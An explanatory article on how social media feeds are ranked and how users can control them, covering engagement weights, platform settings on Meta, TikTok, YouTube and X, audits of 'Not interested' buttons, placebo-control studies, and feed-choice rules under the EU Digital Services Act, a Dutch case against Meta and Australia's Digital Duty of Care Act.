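# User control over algorithmic feeds: settings, third-party tools and the case for choosing your own ranking

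## How does a feed decide what to show, and where can a user intervene?

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter) shows a user. Software called a ranking algorithm gives each available post a score and sorts the posts by it. On most large platforms, the score depends mainly on engagement, which is measured by clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. The company's engineers design the scoring formula and can change it at any time. Users can follow or unfollow accounts and press a few buttons, but they usually can't choose a different formula.

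People disagree about whether users should have a say in how their feeds are ranked. Some critics accuse the platforms of paternalism, of steering people's choices for their own supposed good, and others make the same charge against laws that would change the feeds. Proposals for more user control also differ considerably in what they would let a user change, and understanding those differences requires knowing how software puts a feed together. Companies keep many details private, but the general design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it using company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

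### From candidate pool to finished feed

Platforms don't have time to run their best models on every post each time a user visits, so their software first gathers a candidate pool of a few hundred or a few thousand posts. A post left out of this pool cannot appear in the feed, even if the user would have liked it. Moderation filters remove posts that break the rules, and quick, rough methods pick plausible posts from the rest. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), based on code the company released, reports that X's pool holds about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts match a model of the user's interests. On Instagram, a light model picks about 700 posts from followed accounts and the system then scores about 500, according to Meta's own description, *Instagram Feed AI system*. Meta runs separate systems for suggested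 posts. Its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes one for Facebook that draws on public posts from pages and groups the user may not follow.

Next, machine-learning models score each post in the pool by estimating how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says these estimates are essentially based on how similar users responded to similar posts. The models rely mainly on records of past behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years would produce such records for more than half a million videos.

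The software then combines the estimates into one number, a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃) + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. A weight can be negative if the action signals dislike, as a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This" does. Platforms also add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for posts that look like low-quality news.

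*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is "a judgment made by the platform". In the code that X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Facebook has also changed its weights. According to Narayanan, who draws on leaked documents, it counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like in 2018, then lowered the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after noticing that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation. A weight can't turn out right or wrong as a forecast can, so the weights are the obvious place to ask who should choose.

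X's published code only partly explains how its feed chooses posts. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depends on models, services or settings missing from the release. X has also built its language model, Grok, into the ranking, and Meta's chief executive has said that Meta is working on something similar.

Sorting purely by score tends to let one political story or one prolific friend fill the top of the screen, so a last stage spreads similar posts out. Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* (2021) that Instagram tries not to show too many consecutive posts from one person. Engineers call this re-ranking, a term for any change to the order of a list that another system has already selected. The feed also places advertisements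 among the posts.

### Three posts in three orders

Suppose the pool holds only three posts. The probabilities below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. They are far too high, since Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. The first score uses X's three weights from 2023 and leaves out the other actions that X counts.

| Post | Age | Like | Reply | Repost | Score, X's 2023 weights | Score, user's weights |
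|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 3 hours | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| A stranger's political quarrel | 6 hours | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.03 |
| A council notice of a road closure | 10 minutes | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The quarrel's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.12 + 1.0 × 0.05 = 1.72, nearly all of it from the expected reply. Ranking by engagement therefore puts the quarrel first, then the photos, then the notice. Ranking by time reverses that order. The user has noticed that she mostly replies to posts that annoy her, so when she can set the weights herself, she gives likes and reposts a weight of 1 and replies a weight of −1. This puts the photos first, then the notice, then the quarrel.

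Smaller adjustments might have had no effect. If X's reply weight drops from 13.5 to 5.0 and the other weights stay the same, the quarrel still outscores the photos, 0.70 to 0.31. The photos overtake it only when the reply weight falls below 1.1. A user with a slider marked "replies" could push it most of the way down and see no difference. The platform would also still supply the probabilities and the three posts.

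The order of posts in a feed can affect which ones people want to read. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Ranking Effect* with 585 American users of Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. Participants saw screenshots of ten posts from the site's "popular" page and picked one to three that they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different positions. A post's odds of being picked were roughly 40% lower in the bottom half of the list than at the top. Only 27 people, or 4.6%, named position as a reason for their choices. Position changed which posts got people's attention, but not how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged a post to be.

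A test with a static picture of ten posts understates how much ranking matters, because real feeds are much longer. Most people on Instagram look at less than half of their feed, according to Mosseri, so a low rank can mean that nobody sees a post.

### Why the platforms left time order

Early feeds mostly put the newest post first, which is easy to program and, according to an explainer from Brookings, easy for users to understand. Facebook's feed started in 2006 as an algorithmic selection but had become a real-time stream by March 2009, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign*. That October, Facebook made "Top News" the default and presented it as a summary of what people had missed, The Next Web's *Facebook launches new homepage feed* (2009) reported. In 2011 the company merged everything into one stream with the most interesting stories on top, which Tonkelowitz (2011),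 in *Interesting News, Any Time You Visit*, likened to a "personal newspaper". Twitter's ranking was optional when it began in February 2016. The "best" tweets came first, and refreshing the page brought back the normal stream, as Kokalitcheva (2016) explained in *Twitter’s New Algorithmic Filtering Is Here and Optional*. Instagram extended its ranked feed to everyone that June. It cited overload, saying people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds and almost half of those from their close connections. But the company also told users that people in its trial had liked and commented more, as Owen (2016) reported, and more engagement is good for an advertising business even if it doesn't benefit the reader.

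A following feed contains only posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow, in any order. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, whoever wrote them. People who want the old arrangement back tend to confuse the two. Instagram's "Following" option is both. Social Media Today reported that since November 2025, Grok has ranked X's Following feed by predicted engagement unless the user picks time order. A feed of every post that mentions gardening, newest first, is chronological even if the user follows none of the people posting.

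The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, meaning the use of data about a person's behaviour or traits to predict what to show them. A chronological feed qualifies. A list of the day's most-liked posts would also qualify, on the plain meaning of "profiling", if everyone saw the same list. X's Following feed in its ranked form would not, because the ranking draws on the user's past interactions.

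### Defaults, and two kinds of evidence about what people want

The default feed is the one a user sees on opening the app without choosing anything. On X that is "For You", a ranked mixture of posts from followed accounts and strangers, and users have to switch to Following by hand, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted in January 2026. If an app doesn't remember this choice, users have to make it again at every visit. Twitter started pushing users towards For You in January 2023, but two weeks later it let its website reopen on whichever tab the person had used last, Fortune (2023) reported. Many people may not know they have a choice. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than half of 40 participants did not know that an algorithm curated their Facebook feed.

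Platforms base the default ranking mostly on revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests she wants. Stated preference is what she says she wants, either when asked or by setting a control. The user in the example reveals a taste for quarrels each time she replies to one, but states the opposite when she sets the reply weight to −1. Engineers have a practical reason to favour behaviour, since it gives them far more data. According to Narayanan, YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than the thumbs-up button because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. But behaviour is ambiguous evidence. A person may click on the top post partly because it is on top, and a furious reply looks much like an interested one, a confusion that Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports in X's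 feed.

### Four kinds of control

A user who dislikes a feed's order can try to turn off the ranking, adjust it, alter the result on her own device, or have someone else do the ranking.

Turning off ranking removes the scoring step. On Facebook and Instagram, the "Following" option shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. In the example, the road closure moves to the top, but the friend's photos can end up below forty newer posts. Narayanan, though critical of engagement ranking, doubts that a mainstream platform could offer only a chronological feed.

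A user who tunes a feed keeps the platform's ranking but sends it corrections. On Facebook, "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it, and users can choose favourites whose posts will appear higher. The company decides how much each correction counts. Under X's 2023 weights, a "show less" button would have to cut the quarrel's score by nearly three quarters to rank it below the photos.

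Users can alter a feed on their own device after the platform has selected and ranked the posts. A browser extension, a small program that runs inside a web browser and can change the pages it displays, can hide posts or re-rank them by any rule its author likes. However, *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that an extension can only work with posts the platform has already chosen to send. Re-ranking can't show a user their neighbour's post about a lost cat if that post never made the candidate pool.

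Middleware is third-party software that a user picks to filter or rank a platform's content. The largest working case is on Bluesky, a social network where since 2023 anyone has been able to publish a custom feed, a program that decides which posts to include and how to order them. Such a program can search the network's public posts for the lost cat. Middleware needs access to the platform, normally through an API, a channel through which one program can request data or actions from another. Zhou and colleagues found that even on Bluesky, which set out to support custom feeds, feed creators get less data about what users do than the company has. A creator can therefore choose any weights but may have little data for estimating the probabilities.

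## What controls do the large platforms offer, and do they work?

The large platforms let users turn off ranking in part of the app and correct it elsewhere. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) notes that most of the older tools restrict or moderate what the platform would have served anyway. Since late 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has added tools for requesting topics, sometimes in the user's own words. None of these controls lets a user set the weights that turn predictions into a score.

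### Buttons, filters and separate feeds

The most common control is a "Not interested" button, which counts against a post and others like it. Meta's three apps, TikTok and YouTube all have one, and *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) lists "Not interested in this post" among Twitter's controls. The button can be hard to find. TikTok users must hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to reach it (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*). In 2022, YouTube's button was in a drop-down menu, alongside a stronger "Don't recommend channel" button.

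Users can set keyword filters before they see an unwanted post. Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings that the company updated in March 2026, gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts containing "steak" or a meat emoji. TikTok has a similar filter, and in 2025 it added software that extends the filter to related words, so someone who blocks "remodeling" also sees less about "renovation". Meta also lets people limit political or sensitive recommendations, or "snooze" all suggested posts for 30 days.

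Instagram users can also reset their recommendations, according to the trade publication Net Influencer, and TikTok lets people refresh the For You feed. The effect may not last long. When Kaplan and colleagues opened new TikTok accounts, searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results, 38% to 45% of the next 200 videos in the feed were on that topic. The accounts kept watching every video on the topic, as a person with the same interest might do after a reset.

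The remaining older controls are separate feeds. Facebook and Instagram have a time-ordered Following feed and a Favorites feed limited to accounts the user picks. Threads users can build a feed around chosen topics or people, and X has a Following tab. The user's choice of feed may not last. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* recounts a 2025 Dutch court finding that Facebook and Instagram returned people to a feed based on profiling each time they reopened the app. Meta changed this for Dutch users in January 2026.

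### Topic sliders and plain-language requests

TikTok introduced "Manage Topics" in 2024. Users move a slider for each broad subject, such as sports, travel, humour or current affairs, to get more or less of it in the For You feed.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users an AI-written summary of the topics the system has inferred they like. They can remove topics, add new ones or ask for more or less of each. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the tool on 10 December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos, in the United States. The company extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June, worldwide but in English. A change made in one place now applies in all three. Some recommended posts carry a label, such as "From Running", naming the interest behind the recommendation.

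Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X, first took requests through public posts. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) told users in four countries to publish a post beginning "Dear Algo" and say what they wanted to see more or less of. The request lasts three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change in their own feed. But a person who wants fewer posts about dieting or pregnancy has to say so in public. On 16 June 2026 Threads added "Your Algo", which accepts the same kind of request in private and lets the user choose whether it lasts one, three or seven days, according to *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), a TechCrunch article republished by Ammon News.

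Facebook already let users add and remove topics through its version of Your Algorithm. In October 2026 it added a chatbot prompt for requests in ordinary language, which covers the main feed and Reels (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 13 October 2026). Facebook may also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post. This could fix an old weakness of the button, which doesn't record people's reasons. Someone who rejects a cooking video may dislike the cook, the recipe or cooking in general.

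| Platform and control | What the user can change | How long it lasts | Does behaviour still count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: Following | Limits the feed to followed accounts, newest first | Reset at each session in the version the Dutch court examined; Dutch users' choice now persists | Not for the order |
| Facebook: Your Algorithm | Topics, plus requests in the user's own words | No time limit announced | Yes; the list starts from inferred interests |
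| Instagram: Your Algorithm | Topics to add, remove, raise or lower | No time limit announced | Yes; the list starts from past activity |
| Threads: Dear Algo, Your Algo | Topics, by public or private request | Three days; one, three or seven days | Yes; engaging with requested posts can affect the feed afterwards |
| TikTok: Manage Topics, keyword filters | Amount of each broad topic; words to avoid | No time limit announced | Yes, for ranking in general |
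| TikTok: Not Interested | Fewer videos like this one | Can wear off if the user watches the topic again | Yes |
| YouTube: Not interested, Don't recommend channel | Fewer videos like this one, or from this channel | No time limit announced | Yes |
| X: Following | Limits the feed to followed accounts, ranked or newest first | The website has reopened on the last tab used since 2023 | Yes, unless the user picks time order |

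Nearly all the new tools work by topic, which doesn't suit some complaints. The user in the earlier example disliked political quarrels. If she asks for less politics, she may also lose the political reporting she enjoys, and she will still see quarrels about football and parenting. Facebook's prompt would let her type "fewer arguments", but she would still depend on software to recognise them.

PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reported that Meta hadn't disclosed how it weighs a Dear Algo request against other signals, or what happens when two requests conflict. A request can influence the feed after its three days are up. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that engaging with many of the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them.

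### Why the companies offer these tools

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued in a June 2026 post, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, that choosing whom to follow used to be a real way to shape a feed but stopped working as recommended posts from strangers took over. Search Engine Land quoted him complaining that the system tracks people's behaviour but gives them little chance to say what they want. He thinks this loss of control is part of why people feel uneasy about social media.

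Mosseri also gave a technical reason for acting now. Ranking systems represent each post as a set of coordinates, placing similar posts near each other. Until recently, no person could read those coordinates. A large language model can now describe a cluster of nearby posts as, say, "men's fashion", a label the user can accept or reject. Instagram is also working on letting users make requests about people, moods and types of content.

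He was open about the commercial motive, writing that giving people this power is "in our best interest as a business". According to Ammon News, a better-tailored feed increases engagement because it contains what people are most likely to consume. The tools also give a company data that it would otherwise have to guess from behaviour. Hutchinson (2026) remarks in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that they are also good publicity. Nii Ahene, the founder of Net Influencer, suspects a legal motive. He thinks that once users have declared their interests, Meta can point to those declarations when someone complains about what it recommended.

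These tools can still help the people who use them, but a company that wants engagement has more reason to help someone swap football for cooking than to give her a feed she'll close after five minutes. Meta does offer a daily time limit, though it is only a reminder and doesn't change the ranking.

### What happened when people pressed YouTube's buttons

The largest test of feed controls with real users dates from 2022. *Does This Button Work?*, published by the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube's videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. In four of them, clicking the button triggered one of YouTube's own controls: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. In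 the fifth, clicking the button sent YouTube nothing, and Mozilla used this group to measure what YouTube would have recommended without feedback.

The researchers then counted "bad recommendations", meaning videos similar to one the volunteer had already rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of some pairs of videos, and Mozilla used a machine-learning model it had built to compare the rest. "Don't recommend channel" did best but prevented only 43% of the bad recommendations, Engadget reported. Removing a video from the history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube rejected the criticism and said the method didn't account for how its controls actually work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*.

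That defence is partly reasonable, because "similar" is a broad standard. A viewer who rejects one video about a football match may still want to see others about football. However, many of the volunteers shared Mozilla's view. DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reported that 39.3% of the 2,757 volunteers Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls had no effect at all on their recommendations. Some watched videos while logged out to protect their recommendations.

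A second audit from the same year, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), reached a very different conclusion about "Not interested". It used automated accounts instead of people. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic, for up to half an hour per video, until the topic took up a good part of its YouTube homepage. The account then repeated a single action to try to remove the topic. "Not interested" removed 88% of these recommendations on average. For accounts that had watched videos attacking religion, the topic's share of the homepage fell from 42% to 2%.

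The same researchers surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and weighted the answers by age and gender. The last three columns below come from that survey. The usage figures cover only people who knew of the button and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come from those who had used it to try to avoid them.

| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Topic removed from homepage, Liu and colleagues | Knew it existed | Had used it | Rated effect, out of 5 |
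|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45% | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |

("Dislike" removed 45% when the accounts used it on videos they had already watched and 30% on newly recommended ones.)

The gap between 11% and 88% is probably due in large part to how the two kinds of user behaved. The automated accounts repeatedly pressed one button about one topic and did nothing to contradict it. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally and, as Liu and colleagues point out, may have watched videos like the ones they rejected or pressed YouTube's own buttons as well. The studies also measured different things, videos similar to a rejected video in one and channels on a list in the other. The 88% is best read as what the button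 could do for a very disciplined user, and the 11% as closer to what ordinary users got. The ratings in the last column fit this reading, since people who had used the buttons ranked them in nearly the same order as Mozilla's experiment did, with "Don't recommend channel" first and "Not interested" well behind.

In the automated test, "Don't recommend channel" removed the channels the account had rejected, but YouTube filled much of the space with other channels on the same topic. No button significantly changed the recommendations YouTube shows beside a playing video. Those seem to depend mainly on the video itself, so someone trying to avoid a topic there has to stop watching videos about it.

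### What happened on TikTok

The most detailed recent audit, published by Kaplan and colleagues in May 2026, examined TikTok. TikTok is a hard case for user control because its feed relies heavily on viewing behavior. The company's advice on curating the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". The researchers ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones and studied three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. They also found a way to copy one account's viewing history into several new accounts, which then behaved differently. Because these accounts shared a history, the researchers could attribute differences between their feeds to what each account did after the copying.

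In a first test, copies of an account with a history of watching cooking videos responded to them in three different ways over 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was about as low as for accounts with no history of watching cooking. The copies that pressed the button had watched each cooking video first, which would normally have brought more of them, so the button outweighed the effect of watching.

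The researchers then ran the comparison five times for each topic. "Not Interested" clearly beat skipping in ten of the 15 runs and worked about as well in the other five. Some of the accounts then started watching the topic again. The researchers called it a relapse if such an account received significantly more of the topic than a twin that kept signalling disinterest. This happened in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had skipped and in five for those that had pressed "Not Interested".

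The word "relapse" may make these results sound worse for TikTok than they are. The accounts had gone back to watching, so the feeds didn't fill up again by themselves. Whether the platform should follow the new behaviour or the old instruction may depend on whether the person has rediscovered cooking or is trying to stop betting. Sports betting relapsed least often, in two runs after skipping and one after "Not Interested".

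The accounts were also unusually persistent, rejecting every video they identified as belonging to a single topic. Kaplan and colleagues caution that real users may see smaller effects, and that a statistically clear effect can still disappoint them. For example, one participant interviewed in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) finished a single long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo its influence. Another watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and then found his feed full of posts about AI. Many participants instead steered their feeds by lingering on posts they wanted more of or by following accounts purely to influence recommendations. One had followed 6,000 accounts and had no interest in remembering their names.

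*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) was less encouraging. It repeated earlier experiments after three years and found that watching had the strongest effect on the feed. Data obtained under EU privacy law suggested that TikTok might not take explicit actions into account at all in some of the test scenarios. The findings had also changed a great deal since the original studies, and small changes in how the automated accounts behaved could alter the result. Because results can change this much over time, the 2022 percentages for YouTube may no longer hold. The button tests are also limited evidence about Your Algorithm and Dear Algo, because those tools change a whole topic at once and nobody outside Meta knows how much weight a request gets.

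### Controls that please people without working

*The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) gives a reason to distrust users' reports of whether a control works. In the experiment, people saw a feed with settings that were supposed to adjust it. Some of the settings worked, while others, which the researchers called placebos, changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied when a control was present, whether it worked or not. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

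If the effect is large, a platform could raise satisfaction, and get good survey results, by adding a slider that does nothing. Hsu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a broader sample of 762 American adults, none of whom used their own Twitter feed. Each person chose some topics and browsed a feed of tweets for one minute. Some had a slider for choosing more or less popular tweets, some had an identical slider that only shuffled the tweets, and some had no control. Others had a button that only swapped the first two threads, to test whether people just enjoy clicking.

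The placebo effect nearly disappeared in this study. In the 2018 work, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but here the largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points. People who moved a slider, real or fake, probably felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, while an unused slider on the screen had no effect. Smaller follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users browsing their own feeds also found only a small effect.

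The later study had a better sample, so fake controls probably raise satisfaction less than the 2018 result implied. But the working slider didn't raise it much either. One minute may be too short for a better feed to matter, or people may have wanted to change something other than popularity. In either case, satisfaction is a poor test of whether a setting works. Users rarely have a better one, because platforms seldom document exactly what their settings do and users can't see the feed they would have had otherwise. Kaplan and colleagues could see that feed only because they had copied the accounts.

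### How many people use the controls

Even an effective control helps only the people who know about it. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 94% of American YouTube users knew of "Dislike", but 44% had never heard of "Not interested" and nearly two-thirds didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about each of these last two controls and had received unwanted recommendations, more than 80% had used it. If people who get unwanted recommendations are as likely as other users to know about "Not interested", a little under half of them have ever used it. Some of those may have used it too few times to change their recommendations, since the automated accounts needed many presses.

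Visibility strongly affects whether people use a control. Liu and colleagues report that Mozilla found people were more than twice as likely to reject a video when the button was plainly visible on the recommendation. In the main slider experiment by Hsu and colleagues, only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it, although it was always on screen. In the follow-ups, Twitter users saw their own feeds and used the slider in nearly two-thirds of sessions. People seem readier to adjust a feed they care about. But an experiment that shows someone a slider for a minute probably overstates how often people would open a settings menu at home.

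The platforms have figures on how often people use their controls but seldom publish them. Instagram updated its announcement of Your Algorithm twice in 2026 without saying how many people had used it. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on feed choice for the largest platforms, invited bids in August 2025 for research into "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations", including how often they switch to a non-profiled feed, according to Fabbri.

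Fabbri asks whether people would use more control if they had it. Current usage figures, even if the platforms released them, would be a poor guide. Someone who switched to Instagram's non-profiled feed in 2025 and found the profiled one back the next morning might well have stopped switching, and the company's data would then have counted them as a user of the profiled feed.

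## What do laws require platforms to offer?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and a Dutch court has ordered the company to remember when a user chooses it. A feed setting that resets itself may therefore be illegal in the EU. Australia passed a law in November 2026 under which platforms will probably have to ask people which feed they want to see first. New York and California have restricted profiled feeds for minors, and since 2022 China has required platforms to let users turn such feeds off.

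### Three articles of the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the Act covers online platforms other than those run by small businesses. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in ordering its feeds and why, but it doesn't have to publish their weights. If it offers more than one way of ordering a feed, Article 27(3) requires a control that lets users choose between them and switch at any time. Users must be able to reach this control directly and easily from the part of the app where the feed appears, so a link deep in the account settings isn't enough.

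Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a second option, which Article 27 does not. Each of their "recommender systems", the Act's term for software that suggests or orders content, must have at least one option that involves no profiling. Covering each system matters on an app like Instagram, where the main feed and Reels are separate sections and turning off profiling in one may not affect the other.

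Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or impair their ability to decide freely. Such designs are often called "dark patterns". Under the article, the European Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, such as making one option more prominent than another and repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. But the three articles still allow an app to open on a profiled feed, and they let the company decide what the non-profiled one contains. Fabbri calls the duties vague and notes that, as of July 2026, the Commission had given no official interpretation of Article 27(3). Pressure from the Trump administration may be one reason, though he doubts it is the whole explanation, since the EU has already fined Apple and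 Meta heavily under a different law. He suggests the Commission may prefer to wait and see what platforms do, because companies could easily challenge its idea of a compliant feed on technical grounds.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

While the Commission held back, a private lawsuit produced the first court ruling on these duties. In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta's Irish subsidiary in Amsterdam. It used a fast-track procedure because the Netherlands was due to elect a parliament on 29 October.

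Bits of Freedom complained that the non-profiled option on Facebook and Instagram was hard to find and didn't stay on. The apps went back to a profiled feed at every new session and when a user moved from one section to another. Users who did switch got a noticeably different interface that lacked essential functions.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. Neither article specifies how long a choice must last, but the court inferred the answer from the wording of Article 27(3). It reasoned that selecting the non-profiled feed takes a deliberate act, so moving to another part of the app can't count as a deliberate choice to undo it. The court said that making people choose again every time they open the app "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, so it also conflicts with Article 25. It linked this autonomy to people's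 freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to elections.

According to the judgment of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026), Meta had to keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when the user moved around the app or closed and reopened it. It also had to make the choice directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page, on the home page of Instagram's Android app, and in Reels on both services. The District Court pointed to Meta's own comment sections as a model, where people could tap "For you" or "Latest". If Meta didn't comply within two weeks, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

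Meta had argued that any order should end with the election, because the matter would then no longer be urgent, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that the company didn't intend to comply. That is a harsh reading of two ordinary procedural defences, and the Court of Appeal later acknowledged that its suspension of the order had implied that two weeks was unrealistic. But Meta also overestimated the time it needed, since it made the changes in just over three months.

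The suspension began on 28 October, the day before the election, and lasted until the end of the year. The election was the reason for the urgency, but Dutch voters still had the old interface when they voted. Meta said it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who would have to wait until mid-March while it fixed bugs. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal observed that 4% was still a significant number of people.

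Meta appealed, but it withdrew its main objections the day before the hearing, according to Fabbri. It no longer disputed in the appeal that it had broken the Act, though it told the court that it still disagreed and would contest the point in full proceedings. The main remaining question was whether the claims were urgent. On 10 March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that they were urgent by nature, whether or not an election was near, because they aimed to stop an ongoing violation of the Act and protect people's freedom to gather information. It upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because €5 million gave a company with Meta's finances too little reason to comply. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days, up from 50.

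Bits of Freedom lost on some other points. It had argued that Instagram users on iPhones wouldn't realise that a small "v" beside "For You" led to other feeds, but the court considered the symbol a common sign for a drop-down menu. The court also declined to consider the functions missing from the non-profiled version, because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a legal claim to that complaint. A company can therefore obey the Dutch order and still make its non-profiled feed less useful than the profiled one, though a future claim could change that.

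On 21 May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but doesn't reassess the facts. According to Fabbri, the appeal was still pending in July 2026. If Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version used in the rest of the EU. If it loses, the ruling could influence courts elsewhere, although the order covers only users in the Netherlands. Meta maintains that the Commission and European-level regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. Fabbri thinks this is legally wrong because the Act allows private lawsuits alongside the Commission's enforcement.

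In preliminary findings published in July 2026, the Commission said that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design on Facebook and Instagram, including "highly personalised recommendations" that encourage people to keep scrolling on autopilot. In February it had reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok and suggested that the company adapt its ranking. Neither case is mainly about whether users can find the setting that turns personalisation off. If the Commission confirms its findings, it could require changes to the default feed, which would also help people who never open their settings. The companies can still contest the findings.

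### Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act

Australia's government wants platforms to present the choice of feed to every user, under a plan called "My Feed, My Way". The plan is part of the Digital Duty of Care Act, a broader online safety law. The Act passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 after a deal with the Greens, and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43 on 25 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

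Whether users can opt out of algorithmic feeds under the Act depends on rules that the communications minister, Anika Wells, has yet to make. Some reports imply that Parliament has already created this right. For example, Smalley (2026) wrote in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that users will be able to opt out under the law.

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, released on 8 September 2026, required online services to provide a safe online environment as far as reasonably practicable. As part of that duty, they had to offer "user empowerment tools as required", which let a person manage how a service's design features work for them. The draft's example was control over the kind of content a service recommends. The minister could require particular services to provide particular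 tools, but didn't have to. The provisions on these tools didn't mention following feeds, default feeds or notifications. The Nightly's *Social media laws* pointed out at the time that the draft didn't list the services covered or the tools they would need to provide.

Parliament kept this arrangement. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026), published the day after the vote, explains that the Act lets the minister specify which services must offer the choice and how their controls must work, but doesn't by itself add a button to any app. A later minister could presumably weaken or drop the rules without asking Parliament for a new Act. That could matter after the 2028 election, since the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the whole law if his party wins.

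The September draft also required the minister to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, before naming new kinds of harmful content or harmful design features, but it did not require this for the tools. The government is still consulting the public on them. It took comments on the draft bill for two weeks in September, and the responsible department has since invited comments on the rules that would give users a choice of feed.

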